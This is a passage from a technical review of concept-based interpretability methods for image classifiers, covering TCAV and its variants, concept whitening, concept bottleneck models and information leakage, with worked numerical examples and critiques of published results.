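A concept's vectors may agree across layers and still all represent the wrong thing. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three simpler versions of Elements. In the first, colour and shape were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and no other shapes were. The "red" and "triangle" vectors became more similar with each version, and in the third they were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

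Vectors for different colours often pointed in partly opposite directions, since an object can have only one colour. Moving towards "red" therefore also means moving away from "blue" and "green".

The researchers then tested the class "striped triangles", which doesn't depend on colour. In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" did too. The network found all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so the researchers concluded that it probably wasn't using colour and that the score for "red" was misleading.

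The network's perfect record shows that it doesn't need red, but it could still be using red. In the second version, every red object is a triangle, so red is perfect evidence for a triangle. The network could use that evidence when it is available and still recognise green triangles by their shape. Images of red striped squares, which it never saw in training, would help to show whether it uses red or ignores it.

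Concept vectors can also depend on position. If a vector comes from flattened activations, we can reshape it into a grid and calculate its length at each position. Nicolson and colleagues call these lengths spatial norms. When they trained a vector on stripes always on the left, the lengths on the right were close to zero, so activations there hardly affected the TCAV score.

A concept vector's dependence on location can be a flaw, but it can also help test whether a network treats a concept differently depending on where it appears. For the class "striped triangles on the left", vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while vectors for the same concepts on the right often didn't differ significantly from random vectors.

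They recommend testing several layers, checking that related concepts have the expected similarities, and plotting the spatial norms. They demonstrated this on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise melanoma. Probes for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate with random photographs as negatives, and 60–75% accurate with skin images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept.

The TCAV scores for many of these concepts agreed across layers and looked plausible. But with the expert-labelled negatives, the vector for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to the vector for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues declined to interpret the scores because the vectors probably didn't represent the concepts they were named after.

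"Ruler" had the reverse problem. Some photographs contain a ruler, which has nothing to do with the disease. The probes for it were accurate, but results from one layer suggested that a ruler made a melanoma prediction more likely and results from another suggested the opposite, so the researchers drew no conclusion.

### One vector for all layers

*GCAV* tries to remove disagreement between layers. It first trains an autoencoder for each layer to compress that layer's concept vectors to a common length and expand them again. It then trains another network to make the compressed vectors for one concept similar across layers and different from vectors for random images. A further network combines them into a single global vector. To test a layer, the method expands the global vector back to that layer's size and calculates an ordinary TCAV score.

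The table shows the results for zebras. Each cell gives the mean score across layers, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Concept | GoogLeNet, TCAV | GoogLeNet, GCAV | MobileNetV2, TCAV | MobileNetV2, GCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.783 (0.185) | 0.699 (0.042) | 0.601 (0.145) | 0.600 (0.017) |
| Zigzagged | 0.647 (0.232) | 0.503 (0.027) | 0.618 (0.095) | 0.628 (0.031) |
| Dotted | 0.463 (0.218) | 0.373 (0.019) | 0.484 (0.130) | 0.408 (0.021) |

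The spread falls sharply, but this is weak evidence that the method works, because the third network's training loss directly penalises variation in TCAV scores across layers. Another term keeps the expanded vectors close to what each layer's own aligned vector would give, but the penalty on variation has three times its weight.

Stable scores can also be wrong. The GCAV researchers give "zigzagged" as an example of a concept irrelevant to zebras. But in MobileNetV2 it scores slightly higher than "striped" both before and after they apply their method, and the method only makes this ranking look more certain.

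The best argument for GCAV is that differences between layers may be noise, in which case combining layers should help. In one test, the researchers altered the "dotted" images so that their activations in one GoogLeNet layer resembled those of "striped" images. The ordinary TCAV score for zebras at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the GCAV score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. But a method that reduces the effect of an attack on one layer will also understate a real difference in that layer. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that some differences are real, since texture and race were influential at different depths.

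GCAV doesn't get around the consistency proof either. The expanded vectors may produce similar TCAV scores, but a step along one layer's vector still won't always produce a step along the next layer's. It would be useful to test whether each expanded vector can still distinguish striped images from others at its own layer.

### The last layer as a stand-in

Aslam and colleagues suggest calculating the TCAV score only at the layer just before the class scores, which in ResNet-50 is the average pooling layer. The rest of the network is then linear, so the zebra score is **w** · **a** + *b* and its gradient is **w** for every photograph. The directional derivative *S* is therefore always **w** · **v**. If **w** is (0.4, −0.1) and **v** is (0.8, 0.6), *S* is 0.26 for every zebra photograph and the TCAV score is 1. If *S* were negative, the TCAV score would be 0.

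Nicolson and colleagues generally skip such layers because measuring a share of images is uninformative when all images give the same answer. Aslam and colleagues use these layers to save computation, replacing all the gradient calculations with one multiplication of two vectors. Their method, E-TCAV, uses the result as an estimate for the last few layers. It cut computing time by 12% to 32% on three image classifiers.

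The quality of the estimate depends on how similar the layers' scores are. Aslam and colleagues measure agreement as 1 minus the average difference between two layers' TCAV scores. The table shows agreement with the pooling layer for "stripes" in ResNet-50, tested on several ImageNet animals. They used two kinds of concept vector: the pattern-based vector, which for two groups is the difference between their means, and the normal to an SVM's decision boundary.

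| ResNet-50 block | Pattern-based vector | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (last) | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 15 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| 14 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| 13 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| 12 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

An earlier layer that always scored an uninformative 0.5 would still have an agreement of at least 0.5 with the pooling layer, so the values below 0.5 mean that the scores often pointed in opposite directions.

The perfect agreement in the last block is expected, because this block's scores must match the pooling layer's when both are computed from the same images. Only averaging separates the two layers, and averaging a difference of means gives the same result as taking the difference of the averaged activations.

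Agreement was higher on some other datasets. On a collection of celebrity portraits, it was perfect at all five ResNet-50 blocks tested. But a layer close to the output can still have low agreement. In DenseNet-121, another classifier, agreement on the same portraits was only 0.20 at the layer closest to the pooling layer, compared with 0.999 at the layer before it.

Aslam and colleagues recommend E-TCAV only for the final part of a network. They normally prefer the pattern-based vector because its scores vary less between runs, but they recommend the SVM for ImageNet because it gave better agreement. To choose between them for a new dataset, a researcher would have to calculate the scores at the earlier layers, which is the work E-TCAV is supposed to avoid. Because E-TCAV relies on agreement between layers, it can't show how a concept's influence changes with depth.

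### What a derivative cannot show

A derivative describes the effect of an extremely small change, so it can miss a concept that the prediction depends on completely. Suppose a network measures the amount of striping, *α*, and its zebra score is *α* up to a maximum of 1. For a photograph of a zebra with *α* = 3, adding a few more stripes doesn't change the score, so the derivative is 0 and TCAV doesn't count the photograph as positive. But removing all the stripes would lower the score from 1 to 0.

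Conversely, TCAV can give a high score to a concept that contributed nothing to the predictions for the test photographs. For example, the classifier's score for "fire engine" might rise as the activations move towards "striped", even if no fire engine in the test set has stripes.

Researchers can learn more by making a large change to the activations and running the rest of the network. The simplest way to remove a concept is to subtract the part of the activations that lies along its vector:

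**a**′ = **a** − (**a** · **v**)**v**

With the earlier linear zebra score, leaving out the constant, an image with activations (2, 1) scores 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.70. The strength of the concept is **a** · **v** = 2.2, so removing it means subtracting 2.2**v**, which leaves activations of (0.24, −0.32) and a zebra score of 0.128. If the horse score stayed at 0.3, the label would switch from zebra to horse.

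The drop of 0.572 is the concept's strength multiplied by the derivative, 2.2 × 0.26. For an image with a strength of 0.1, the drop would be only 0.026, but TCAV would count both images equally. In a nonlinear network, we can't calculate the drop by this multiplication and have to run the later layers to measure it.

Adding a concept works the same way, by replacing **a** with **a** + *t***v** for a chosen amount *t*. Adding "striped" to the activations for photographs of horses tests whether that direction is enough to make the network label those photographs as zebras, while removing it for photographs of zebras tests whether the network needs it for that label.

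Both tests can create activations that no photograph would produce. In the example, the second activation became negative, which can't happen directly after a ReLU. The label might therefore change because the later layers received unfamiliar input rather than because the concept was missing. Zero may also be the wrong baseline for the concept's strength, since images without stripes don't necessarily average zero along the "striped" vector.

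### Removing several concepts at once

Removing one concept at a time can miss concepts that serve as backups for each other. If a network can recognise a zebra from either its stripes or its mane, removing just one doesn't change the prediction, so both seem unimportant. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) therefore look for sets of concepts.

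An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is enough to keep the network's prediction, whatever happens to the other concepts. Dropping any concept from the set would break this guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose removal changes the prediction. In the zebra example, {stripes} and {mane} are both abductive explanations, and {stripes, mane} is the only contrastive one. Every contrastive set must include at least one concept from each abductive set, because otherwise a sufficient set would remain and the prediction would not change. One of the researchers' search algorithms uses this rule to find both kinds of explanation.

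Checking that a set is sufficient would normally require testing every combination of the other concepts, which is impossible with a vocabulary of 300. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original one, so they need only one test, removing all the other concepts at once. They report evidence for this assumption, but where it fails, a set could pass the test without being sufficient.

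A concept can be defined by captions instead of a set of images. CLIP, a model trained on images and text, turns captions that mention the concept into a vector. A linear map, fitted on training images, connects the classifier's activations to CLIP's. Using captions avoids collecting images labelled for the concept, but the results depend on the quality of the map.

The concept "harbour" alone was sufficient for the network to classify one photograph of a ship correctly, and "forest" was sufficient for one of a deer. These results suggest that the networks could rely on the background, much like a boat probe that detects water instead of boats.

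The researchers compared three ways to remove concepts. The first makes the smallest change to the activations that removes any component along the unwanted concepts' vectors and keeps the strengths of the other concepts the same. The second, SPLiCE, rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concept vectors and leaves out the unwanted ones. The third, LEACE, transforms the activations so that no linear classifier can detect the concept.

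The choice greatly affected how many sufficient sets the searches found. For cars that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, the most productive search found an average of 548 sets per image with the first method and 92 with SPLiCE. With LEACE, which takes much more computation, no search found any within its limits. For VGG19, SPLiCE often changed the prediction before it had removed anything, so the researchers stopped using it for that model.

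One image can have hundreds of valid explanations, so a single set such as {harbour} can't be the whole reason for a prediction. Canizales and colleagues therefore count how often each set recurs across images with the same outcome, such as misclassified trucks.

These experiments change what the network computes, so they provide more direct evidence of use than a derivative does. But they still depend on the concept vectors. If a "boat" vector also represents water, removing it removes some of the water too, and the label may change for that reason. Removing "water" separately would help check this. It would also help to remove random directions, scaled to change the activations by the same amount. If these changed the label just as often, the effect would have little to do with boats.

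## Training a layer whose axes are concepts

Ordinary training does not specifically encourage a network to represent "boat" separately from "water". Chen and colleagues address this with concept whitening, which replaces a step already present in many convolutional networks and reserves one axis of the layer for each chosen concept.

### Centring, decorrelating and rotating

Concept whitening replaces batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately. During training, batch normalisation subtracts the channel's mean over a batch of images and divides by the standard deviation, and most versions then apply a learned scale and shift. This makes deep networks easier to train, but correlated channels stay correlated.

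Whitening removes such correlations too. Suppose a layer has two channels with mean zero and the covariance matrix

Σ = [[2.5, 1.5], [1.5, 2.5]]

Each channel has a variance of 2.5, and their correlation is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Batch normalisation would divide both channels by √2.5 and leave the correlation at 0.6. If we plot the images as points, they form a cloud that is wide along the diagonal (1, 1), where the variance is 4, and narrow along (1, −1), where it is 1. To make the cloud round, we need to halve distances along (1, 1) and leave distances along (1, −1) alone. The whitening matrix does both:

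*W* = [[0.75, −0.25], [−0.25, 0.75]]

It turns (1, 1) into (0.5, 0.5) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The general formula is *W* = *D*Λ^(−1/2)*D*ᵀ, where the columns of *D* are the cloud's main directions and Λ holds the variances along them.

Suppose the mean activation of the airplane images is (2, 2). Whitening moves it to (1, 1), since each coordinate becomes 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. The unit vector pointing at this mean, (1, 1)/√2, becomes the airplane axis. The airplane images average 1.41 on this axis, while the main dataset averages 0. The perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, can represent another concept or stay unlabelled.

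We can choose the axes freely because a round cloud looks the same from every side. Rotating it changes neither the variances nor the zero correlations. If the columns of *Q* are the new axes, the layer's output for activations **z** with mean **μ** is

*Q*ᵀ*W*(**z** − **μ**)

For a single concept with mean activation **m**, the score on its axis is proportional to

(**m** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**z** − **μ**)

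This is the formula for Fisher's linear discriminant, except that Σ describes the whole main dataset instead of the variation within each group. A concept axis is therefore closely related to a linear probe, but the later layers receive the axis as one of their inputs and can adapt to it during training.

In a convolutional layer, *W* and *Q* are the same at every position, so a concept's axis produces a grid that shows where in the photograph the concept seems to be. The alignment step needs one score per image. Chen and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the grid to a single score and chose to max-pool it, then average the result.

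### Two objectives in turns

Let Φ be the layers before the concept layer, with weights θ, and *g* the layers after it, with weights ω. If ψ stands for centring and whitening, the classification objective is

minimise over θ, ω, *W* and **μ**: mean of ℓ(*g*(*Q*ᵀψ(Φ(*x*))), *y*)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss for an image *x* with label *y*. The alignment objective is

maximise over *Q*: Σⱼ (mean of **q**ⱼ · ψ(Φ(*x*)) over the images of concept *j*), subject to *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*

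Here **q**ⱼ is column *j* of *Q*, the axis for concept *j*. The constraint keeps every axis at length 1, because otherwise longer axes would raise the scores without limit. It also keeps the axes at right angles to each other, since "bus" and "car" might otherwise end up with almost the same axis.

Training alternates between the two objectives. On ordinary batches, gradient descent updates θ and ω while *Q* stays fixed, and running averages update *W* and **μ**. After every 20 batches, the researchers pass a batch of images for each concept through the network and update only *Q*. An ordinary gradient step would break the constraint, so they use the Cayley transform:

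*Q* ← (*I* + (η/2)*A*)⁻¹ (*I* − (η/2)*A*) *Q*, with *A* = *GQ*ᵀ − *QG*ᵀ

where *G* is the gradient of the alignment loss and η is the step size. The matrix in front of *Q* is always a rotation, so the axes stay perpendicular.

The concept images therefore determine only which way the axes point, and the filters adapt to those axes through the classification loss. As with TCAV, the concept images can come from a separate collection. In practice, the method replaces one batch normalisation layer in a trained network and trains the network for one more pass over the dataset.

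### What whitening costs and what it separates

Chen and colleagues tested this on Places365, with objects cropped from MS COCO as concepts. The table shows top-1 accuracy, averaged over five runs with three random concepts each and over different positions of the concept layer.

| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
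| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

All the differences in accuracy are below one percentage point. In ResNet-50, accuracy stayed between 54.6% and 55.3% at all 16 positions tested, and increasing the number of concepts from three to nine in ResNet-18 reduced accuracy by less than half a point. Small differences are expected because later layers can undo both whitening and rotation. Most axes have no assigned concept, including 505 of the 512 at layer 16 of ResNet-18 when seven concepts are used.

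The researchers then measured how well the layer separates concepts. For each pair of concepts, they took the average cosine similarity between images of one and images of the other, and divided it by the geometric mean of the average similarities within each concept. With seven concepts at layer 16 of ResNet-18, this ratio was 0.94 in the standard network and 0.35 with concept whitening. Before the division, the average similarity between concepts was 0.74 in the standard network and 0.05 with concept whitening.

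They also tried an auxiliary concept loss, an extra term that trains the first few channels to classify the concept images. The ratio fell only to 0.85, and the undivided similarity stayed around 0.74. A layer can evidently learn to classify concepts while its representations of images from different concepts still point in similar directions, for example because they share a large common component.

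These similarities are evidence for whitening but not for the concept axes. Rotation preserves angles, so *Q* can affect the ratio only indirectly, by influencing how the filters train. Whitening alone might have produced about the same 0.35.

The researchers used AUC to test the individual axes, checking whether images of each of 14 concepts scored higher on that concept's axis than images of the other 79 MS COCO concepts. Across eight layers, concept whitening generally did better than TCAV's concept vectors, a similar method called IBD, and the best single filter for each concept.

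This comparison favours concept whitening. The classifiers behind the TCAV vectors learned to tell cropped objects from random photographs of scenes, but the test was to pick out one kind of cropped object among others. A vector that mostly detected close-ups would do well in training and badly in the test. Concept whitening's training was closer to the test because it fitted seven kinds of crop together, on perpendicular axes. Training the TCAV classifiers with crops of other objects as negatives would make the comparison fairer.

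### Which axes the classifier uses

To measure how much the network relies on a concept, Chen and colleagues shuffle the values on its axis among the test images and divide the new loss by the original loss. A ratio of 1 means the axis made no difference. At layer 16, "airplane" was much more important for the class "airfield" than unrelated concepts were, but the ratio for "airplane" was close to 1 for the class "bedroom".

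Shuffling makes a large change to the activations, so it can detect effects that a derivative misses. It can still underestimate a concept's importance, because any information about airplanes on the other axes stays in place.

The researchers also applied the method to a ResNet-18 that classified 9,058 images of skin lesions as malignant or not. Balanced accuracy averaged 72.3% across positions of the concept whitening layer, compared with 71.7% without concept whitening. They chose the concepts "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm" because the dataset already recorded them. Age had a ratio of about 1. Size was more important than roughly three quarters of the 512 axes.

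The most important axis had no label. In the images that scored highest on it, the evidence seemed to come mainly from the border of the lesion, and doctors use irregular borders to recognise melanoma. The researchers suggest labelling irregular borders and giving them their own axis. Looking at the highest-scoring images is a useful way to find missing concepts, but ten images and a plausible medical explanation are not enough to establish what the axis represents.

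### Airplanes and beds at different depths

At layer 2 of ResNet-18, the top images for the "airplane" axis mostly showed pale objects on blue, those for "bed" had warm colours, and those for "person" had dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light. At layer 16, the top images for each axis showed the concept itself.

Chen and colleagues tested which parts of a photograph mattered by covering one small patch at a time and recording how far the score fell. At layer 12, the "horse" axis responded to shapes like horses' legs, and the "person" axis to hands and faces. At layer 16, the "horse" axis responded to the animal's body. When the main dataset lacked a concept, the axis for that concept sometimes responded to something else. The "umbrella" axis, for example, responded to tents.

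AUC also rose between the two layers, by an amount that depended on how the researchers turned the grid into a single score.

| Score | Airplane, layer 2 | Airplane, layer 16 | Bed, layer 2 | Bed, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.820 | 0.981 | 0.687 | 0.853 |
| Maximum | 0.716 | 0.992 | 0.589 | 0.904 |
| Mean after max pooling | 0.818 | 0.993 | 0.692 | 0.906 |

To follow individual photographs across depth, the researchers also plotted each one's percentile rank on the "bed" axis against its rank on the "airplane" axis for each position of the concept layer, then joined the points in order of depth. A photograph of a blue bed first ranked higher on "airplane" than on "bed", but at deeper layers it rose towards the top on "bed" and fell on "airplane". A sunset started high on "bed", presumably because of its warm colours, and later rose on "airplane". The researchers suggest that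 the network may use sky to detect airplanes. If so, even a late axis with an AUC of 0.99 partly represents the object's surroundings.

### Whether the axes show gradual learning

Chen and colleagues interpret these results as showing how a network gradually learns a concept over its layers. But they replaced one layer at a time, so each point on a photograph's trajectory comes from a separately fine-tuned network. Their AUC curves for 14 concepts summarise 16 networks (two groups of seven concepts at eight positions). The networks share a starting point and had only one more pass of training, so they are probably similar. But the error bars on the AUC curves come from splitting the test images into five parts, so they don't include differences between training runs.

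Percentile ranks also make movements look larger. The researchers plotted ranks because most photographs score close to zero on both axes, but with so many scores close together, a tiny change can move a photograph past thousands of others.

The early axes are the hardest to interpret. The alignment step gives every concept an axis, whether or not the layer represents the concept. At layer 2, it chooses a direction that gives airplane images high scores, and that direction may respond to a pale object on a blue background only because this is the best correlate available. What an axis appears to represent also depends on the scoring method. When the researchers used the maximum instead of the mean after max pooling, the early "bed" axis seemed to respond to boundaries between colours instead of warm colours, so warm colours can't be the only early form of "bed" in this network.

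A better test would follow photographs through a single frozen network, with **μ**, *W* and *Q* calculated at every layer. This is possible because the alignment step doesn't need to change any filters. The test could also give an axis to a fake concept made of random crops. If the fake concept's top images at layer 2 shared a colour or texture as clearly as those for "airplane", the apparent early form of "airplane" would be weak evidence of how the network recognises airplanes.

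### Correlated concepts and later variants

Perpendicular axes are a poor fit for concepts that naturally occur together. In the two-channel example, suppose the mean activation of "sky" images is (2, 1), which whitening moves to (1.25, 0.25). The direction of this whitened mean is only 34 degrees from that of the airplane mean, so two perpendicular axes can't point at both. The pair that maximises the alignment objective is about (0.32, 0.95) for "airplane" and (0.95, −0.32) for "sky". On the airplane axis, the airplane images' average score falls from 1.41 to 1.26, and the sky images average 0.63.

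Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, giving airplanes and sky as an example. They suggest grouping related concepts into general topics and allowing correlations within a topic but not between topics. Donnelly, Chen, Rudin and colleagues developed a version along these lines. It divides the layer into subspaces for high-level concepts, and each subspace has some labelled axes and some free ones. This design also addresses the Donnelly team's objection that the original method leaves many axes unlabelled.

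Other variants change the objective of the alignment step. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) adds a term that preserves the relations between parent and child concepts in a hierarchy of 21 concepts. *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2024) aligns the axes with weaker supervision. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies the method beyond images, in networks that classify materials.

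Researchers can also separate concept vectors without changing the network. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) found that "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" had very similar vectors in a network trained on celebrity portraits, where they often occur together. Its remedy adds a penalty to the loss used to train the vectors:

‖*CC*ᵀ − *I*‖²

where each row of *C* is one concept vector. The penalty is zero when the vectors have length 1 and are all perpendicular. If its weight is too high, the result is likely to be a set of perpendicular directions that no longer match their concepts.

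### Concept bottleneck models

After concept whitening, the later layers can still use hundreds of unlabelled axes. A concept bottleneck model prevents this. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) shrink one layer to one neuron per concept and predict the class label from those neurons alone. An extra loss trains each neuron to predict its concept, so the training images need concept labels as well as class labels.

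If *g* maps the image to concepts and *f* maps concepts to the label, there are three ways to train them:

- Independent training fits *f* on the true concept labels and *g* on the images.
- Sequential training fits *g* first, then fits *f* on the concepts that *g* predicts.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.

The researchers tested these on two datasets. One contains knee X-rays that radiologists had graded for arthritis, with ten concepts such as bone spurs. The other, CUB, covers 200 bird species and 112 attributes. In the table, the knee error is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

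| Model | Knee grade error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |
| Auxiliary concept loss | 0.425 | 16.2% | – |

The bottleneck did not increase the error on the X-rays, but it added between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points to the error on birds. The auxiliary concept loss gave the lowest error on birds. However, a model trained with this loss predicts concepts as a side output, so changing those predictions has no effect on the predicted species.

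Training a network only on species doesn't necessarily make these concepts easy to read with a linear probe. A linear probe on the standard network made almost three times as many concept errors as the bottleneck. Its average F1 score, which is less misleading than the error rate for rare attributes, was 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the bottleneck.

The bird labels made the attributes easier to predict. Koh and colleagues replaced the noisy attribute labels with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wing", even when its wings are hidden. Each species then has a fixed list of attributes, so a network could predict them all by recognising the species, without detecting the wings.

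*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raises a similar doubt. It used interpretability methods to trace concept predictions back to the image and found that the predictions didn't correspond to anything meaningful there.

The main benefit of a bottleneck is that people can correct it. On the X-rays, replacing just two predicted concepts with a radiologist's values reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten concepts were replaced, the independently trained model improved most, because its *f* had learned from true concept values.

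A bottleneck can also reduce reliance on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new scenes, giving each species one type of background in training and a different one in the test. On the test images, the standard network had an error of 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. Several species share each attribute, so the attributes were less tied to a single background.

### Adding concepts to a trained network

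Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019), in *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, added a concept layer to a trained PSPNet, a network that assigns every pixel of a street photograph to one of 19 classes. They first trained linear detectors for 70 materials and parts, such as metal and door, using pixel labels from an extended version of Broden. They then inserted the detectors into the network, so that the later layers received only the detectors' outputs, and retrained those layers.

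| Position of the concept layer | Channels before it | Mean IoU | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 128 | 74.4% | 95.5% |
| Block 2 | 256 | 74.7% | 95.5% |
| Block 3 | 512 | 73.1% | 95.1% |
| Block 4 | 1,024 | 76.2% | 95.5% |
| After pyramid pooling | 4,096 | 72.8% | 94.7% |
| Second-to-last layer | 512 | 65.1% | 94.3% |
| No concept layer, same extra training | – | 76.2% | 95.6% |

At block 4, the concept layer barely reduced the network's performance, and the network used it in roughly the expected way. When the researchers set all positive evidence for car parts to zero there, the IoU for cars fell from 93.9% to 0%, while the IoU for buildings fell only from 91.4% to 90.4%. The IoU for trucks fell from 81.1% to 5.6%, perhaps because trucks and cars have similar parts.

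The good result at block 1 is harder to explain. A linear detector that early is unlikely to recognise doors well, yet a network that relied entirely on such detectors lost less than two points. The "door" channel probably carried colours and edges that later layers could use for other purposes. This would also explain why, with 86 or more concepts, it made hardly any difference whether the chosen concepts were relevant to street scenes.

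The complex layers after the bottleneck make this difficult to check, and Marcos et al. (2020) criticise the design for that reason in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*. They also criticise a purely linear final step, because each concept must then contribute independently of the others. They propose sparse groups of concepts as a compromise.

Post-hoc bottlenecks do use a linear final step, and they leave the trained network unchanged. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, first find a concept vector **c**ᵢ for each concept, using an SVM and 50 pairs of images. They then describe each photograph by its scores along these vectors,

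(**z** · **c**ᵢ) / ‖**c**ᵢ‖²

where **z** is the photograph's list of activations at the end of the network. A linear classifier with a penalty that favours few concepts predicts the label from these scores. Where labelled images are scarce, CLIP can turn the name of a concept into a vector instead.

Accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, but only from 61.2% to 58.8% on CUB. Replacing the labelled concepts with a larger set from CLIP raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to 60.0%. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead extracts concepts from the network's own activations, uses multimodal language models to describe them, and rebuilds each image's activations from a sparse combination of them.

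Yuksekgonul and colleagues also offer a hybrid that recovers most of the lost accuracy by adding a second linear classifier, which uses the full activations. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 68.0% with the original concepts. They found that the extra classifier mostly changed predictions that the concepts had gotten wrong. But *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) notes that with such shortcuts, the prediction no longer depends only on the concepts.

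| Method | Position of the concept layer | Supervision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept whitening | Replaces a batch normalisation layer at any depth | Separate sets of concept images | Under 1 point |
| Concept bottleneck | Near the end, as the only input to the label predictor | Concept labels on the training images | None for knees, 2 to 7 points for birds |
| Semantic bottleneck | Inserted at a chosen depth | Pixel labels from another dataset | 0 to 11 points of mean IoU with 70 concepts |
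| Post-hoc bottleneck | After the network's last hidden layer | Concept images or names | 2 to 18 points, or up to about 2 for the hybrid |

### Leakage

A concept unit can be accurate and still pass on information that has nothing to do with its concept. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a unit for "striped" gives these outputs:

| Animal | Truly striped? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | yes | 0.9 |
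| Tiger | yes | 0.7 |
| Lion | no | 0.3 |
| Horse | no | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the unit is right every time, but its exact output also identifies the animal. If the four animals are equally common, the true concept carries one bit of information about the label and the output carries two. The later layers can use the extra bit to tell zebras from tigers, while to anyone who inspects the network, the prediction will appear to be based on "striped".

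*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind, task leakage, as

*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)

where *Ĉ*ᵢ is the unit's output, *C*ᵢ the true concept and *Y* the label. Inter-concept leakage means that a unit carries more information about another concept than its own concept does. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its unit for "young" because the team helps it predict "male".

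Joint training encourages leakage because extra information in the concept predictions can lower the label loss. Koh and colleagues trained one of their joint models for the X-rays with a concept-loss weight of only 0.01. When they replaced its predicted concepts with the true values, the error rose slightly. The later layers had apparently learned to rely on something other than the concepts.

Concept whitening also leaks information about a concept into axes that aren't aligned with it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) aligned two axes with two concepts, left out a third concept, and reached AUCs above 0.9. The researchers then trained a small convolutional network to predict a concept from a single axis's grid of values. The network could predict any of the three concepts from any axis, including unlabelled ones, with more than 95% accuracy.

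Whitening can't prevent this because it removes only linear correlations. If one axis takes values spread evenly around zero and another contains their squares, the two are uncorrelated, yet the first completely determines the second. A convolutional probe can also recognise shapes in a grid whose overall score reflects only one concept. A probe's success doesn't show that the classifier uses the information.

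### Measuring and limiting leakage

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares leakage in four kinds of bottleneck. In the table, concept-task leakage is the average size of task leakage over all concepts, and inter-concept leakage is an average over pairs of concepts.

| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM, which gives each concept a vector | 0.098 | 0.024 |
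| ProbCBM, which gives each concept a distribution | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These figures come from one training run of each model, so small differences may not be reliable. ECBM's near-zero score is not a success in the usual sense, because the model predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept outputs therefore don't have to carry extra information.

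The result can also depend on the estimator. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested their own information measure, mainly on synthetic data. They found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate the information, and that XGBoost, which is based on decision trees, was the most reliable. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* uses a simpler measure. It trains one linear SVM on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, and counts it as leakage if the second has a higher F1 score.

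The most direct remedy is to round each output to 0 or 1 before predicting the label. The zebra and the tiger would then both give 1, and the extra bit would disappear. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) regards rounding as an ad hoc limit on information. It argues that an ordinary bottleneck has no real limit, because the concept loss rewards a unit for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. Its goal is therefore a representation that is sufficient, containing all the information about the concept, and minimal, containing nothing else.

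*Concept Flow Models* (2026) instead arranges the decision as a tree, with a separate set of concepts at each branching point. It argues that a flat bottleneck can separate classes even if its concept vectors are random and therefore meaningless. If the activations have *d* dimensions and the classes are linearly separable, a number of random vectors proportional to *d* is enough to preserve that separation with high probability. A tree with *m* branching points needs about *m* times as many, because each point has to solve its own classification problem with its own concepts.

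This makes it harder for a large set of meaningless concepts to produce good accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that a unit trained on "striped" represents only stripes. Because meaningless concepts can produce good accuracy, one control for any post-hoc bottleneck is to replace the concept vectors with the same number of random ones and retrain the final classifier. If accuracy hardly drops, the named concepts weren't the reason for the original accuracy.

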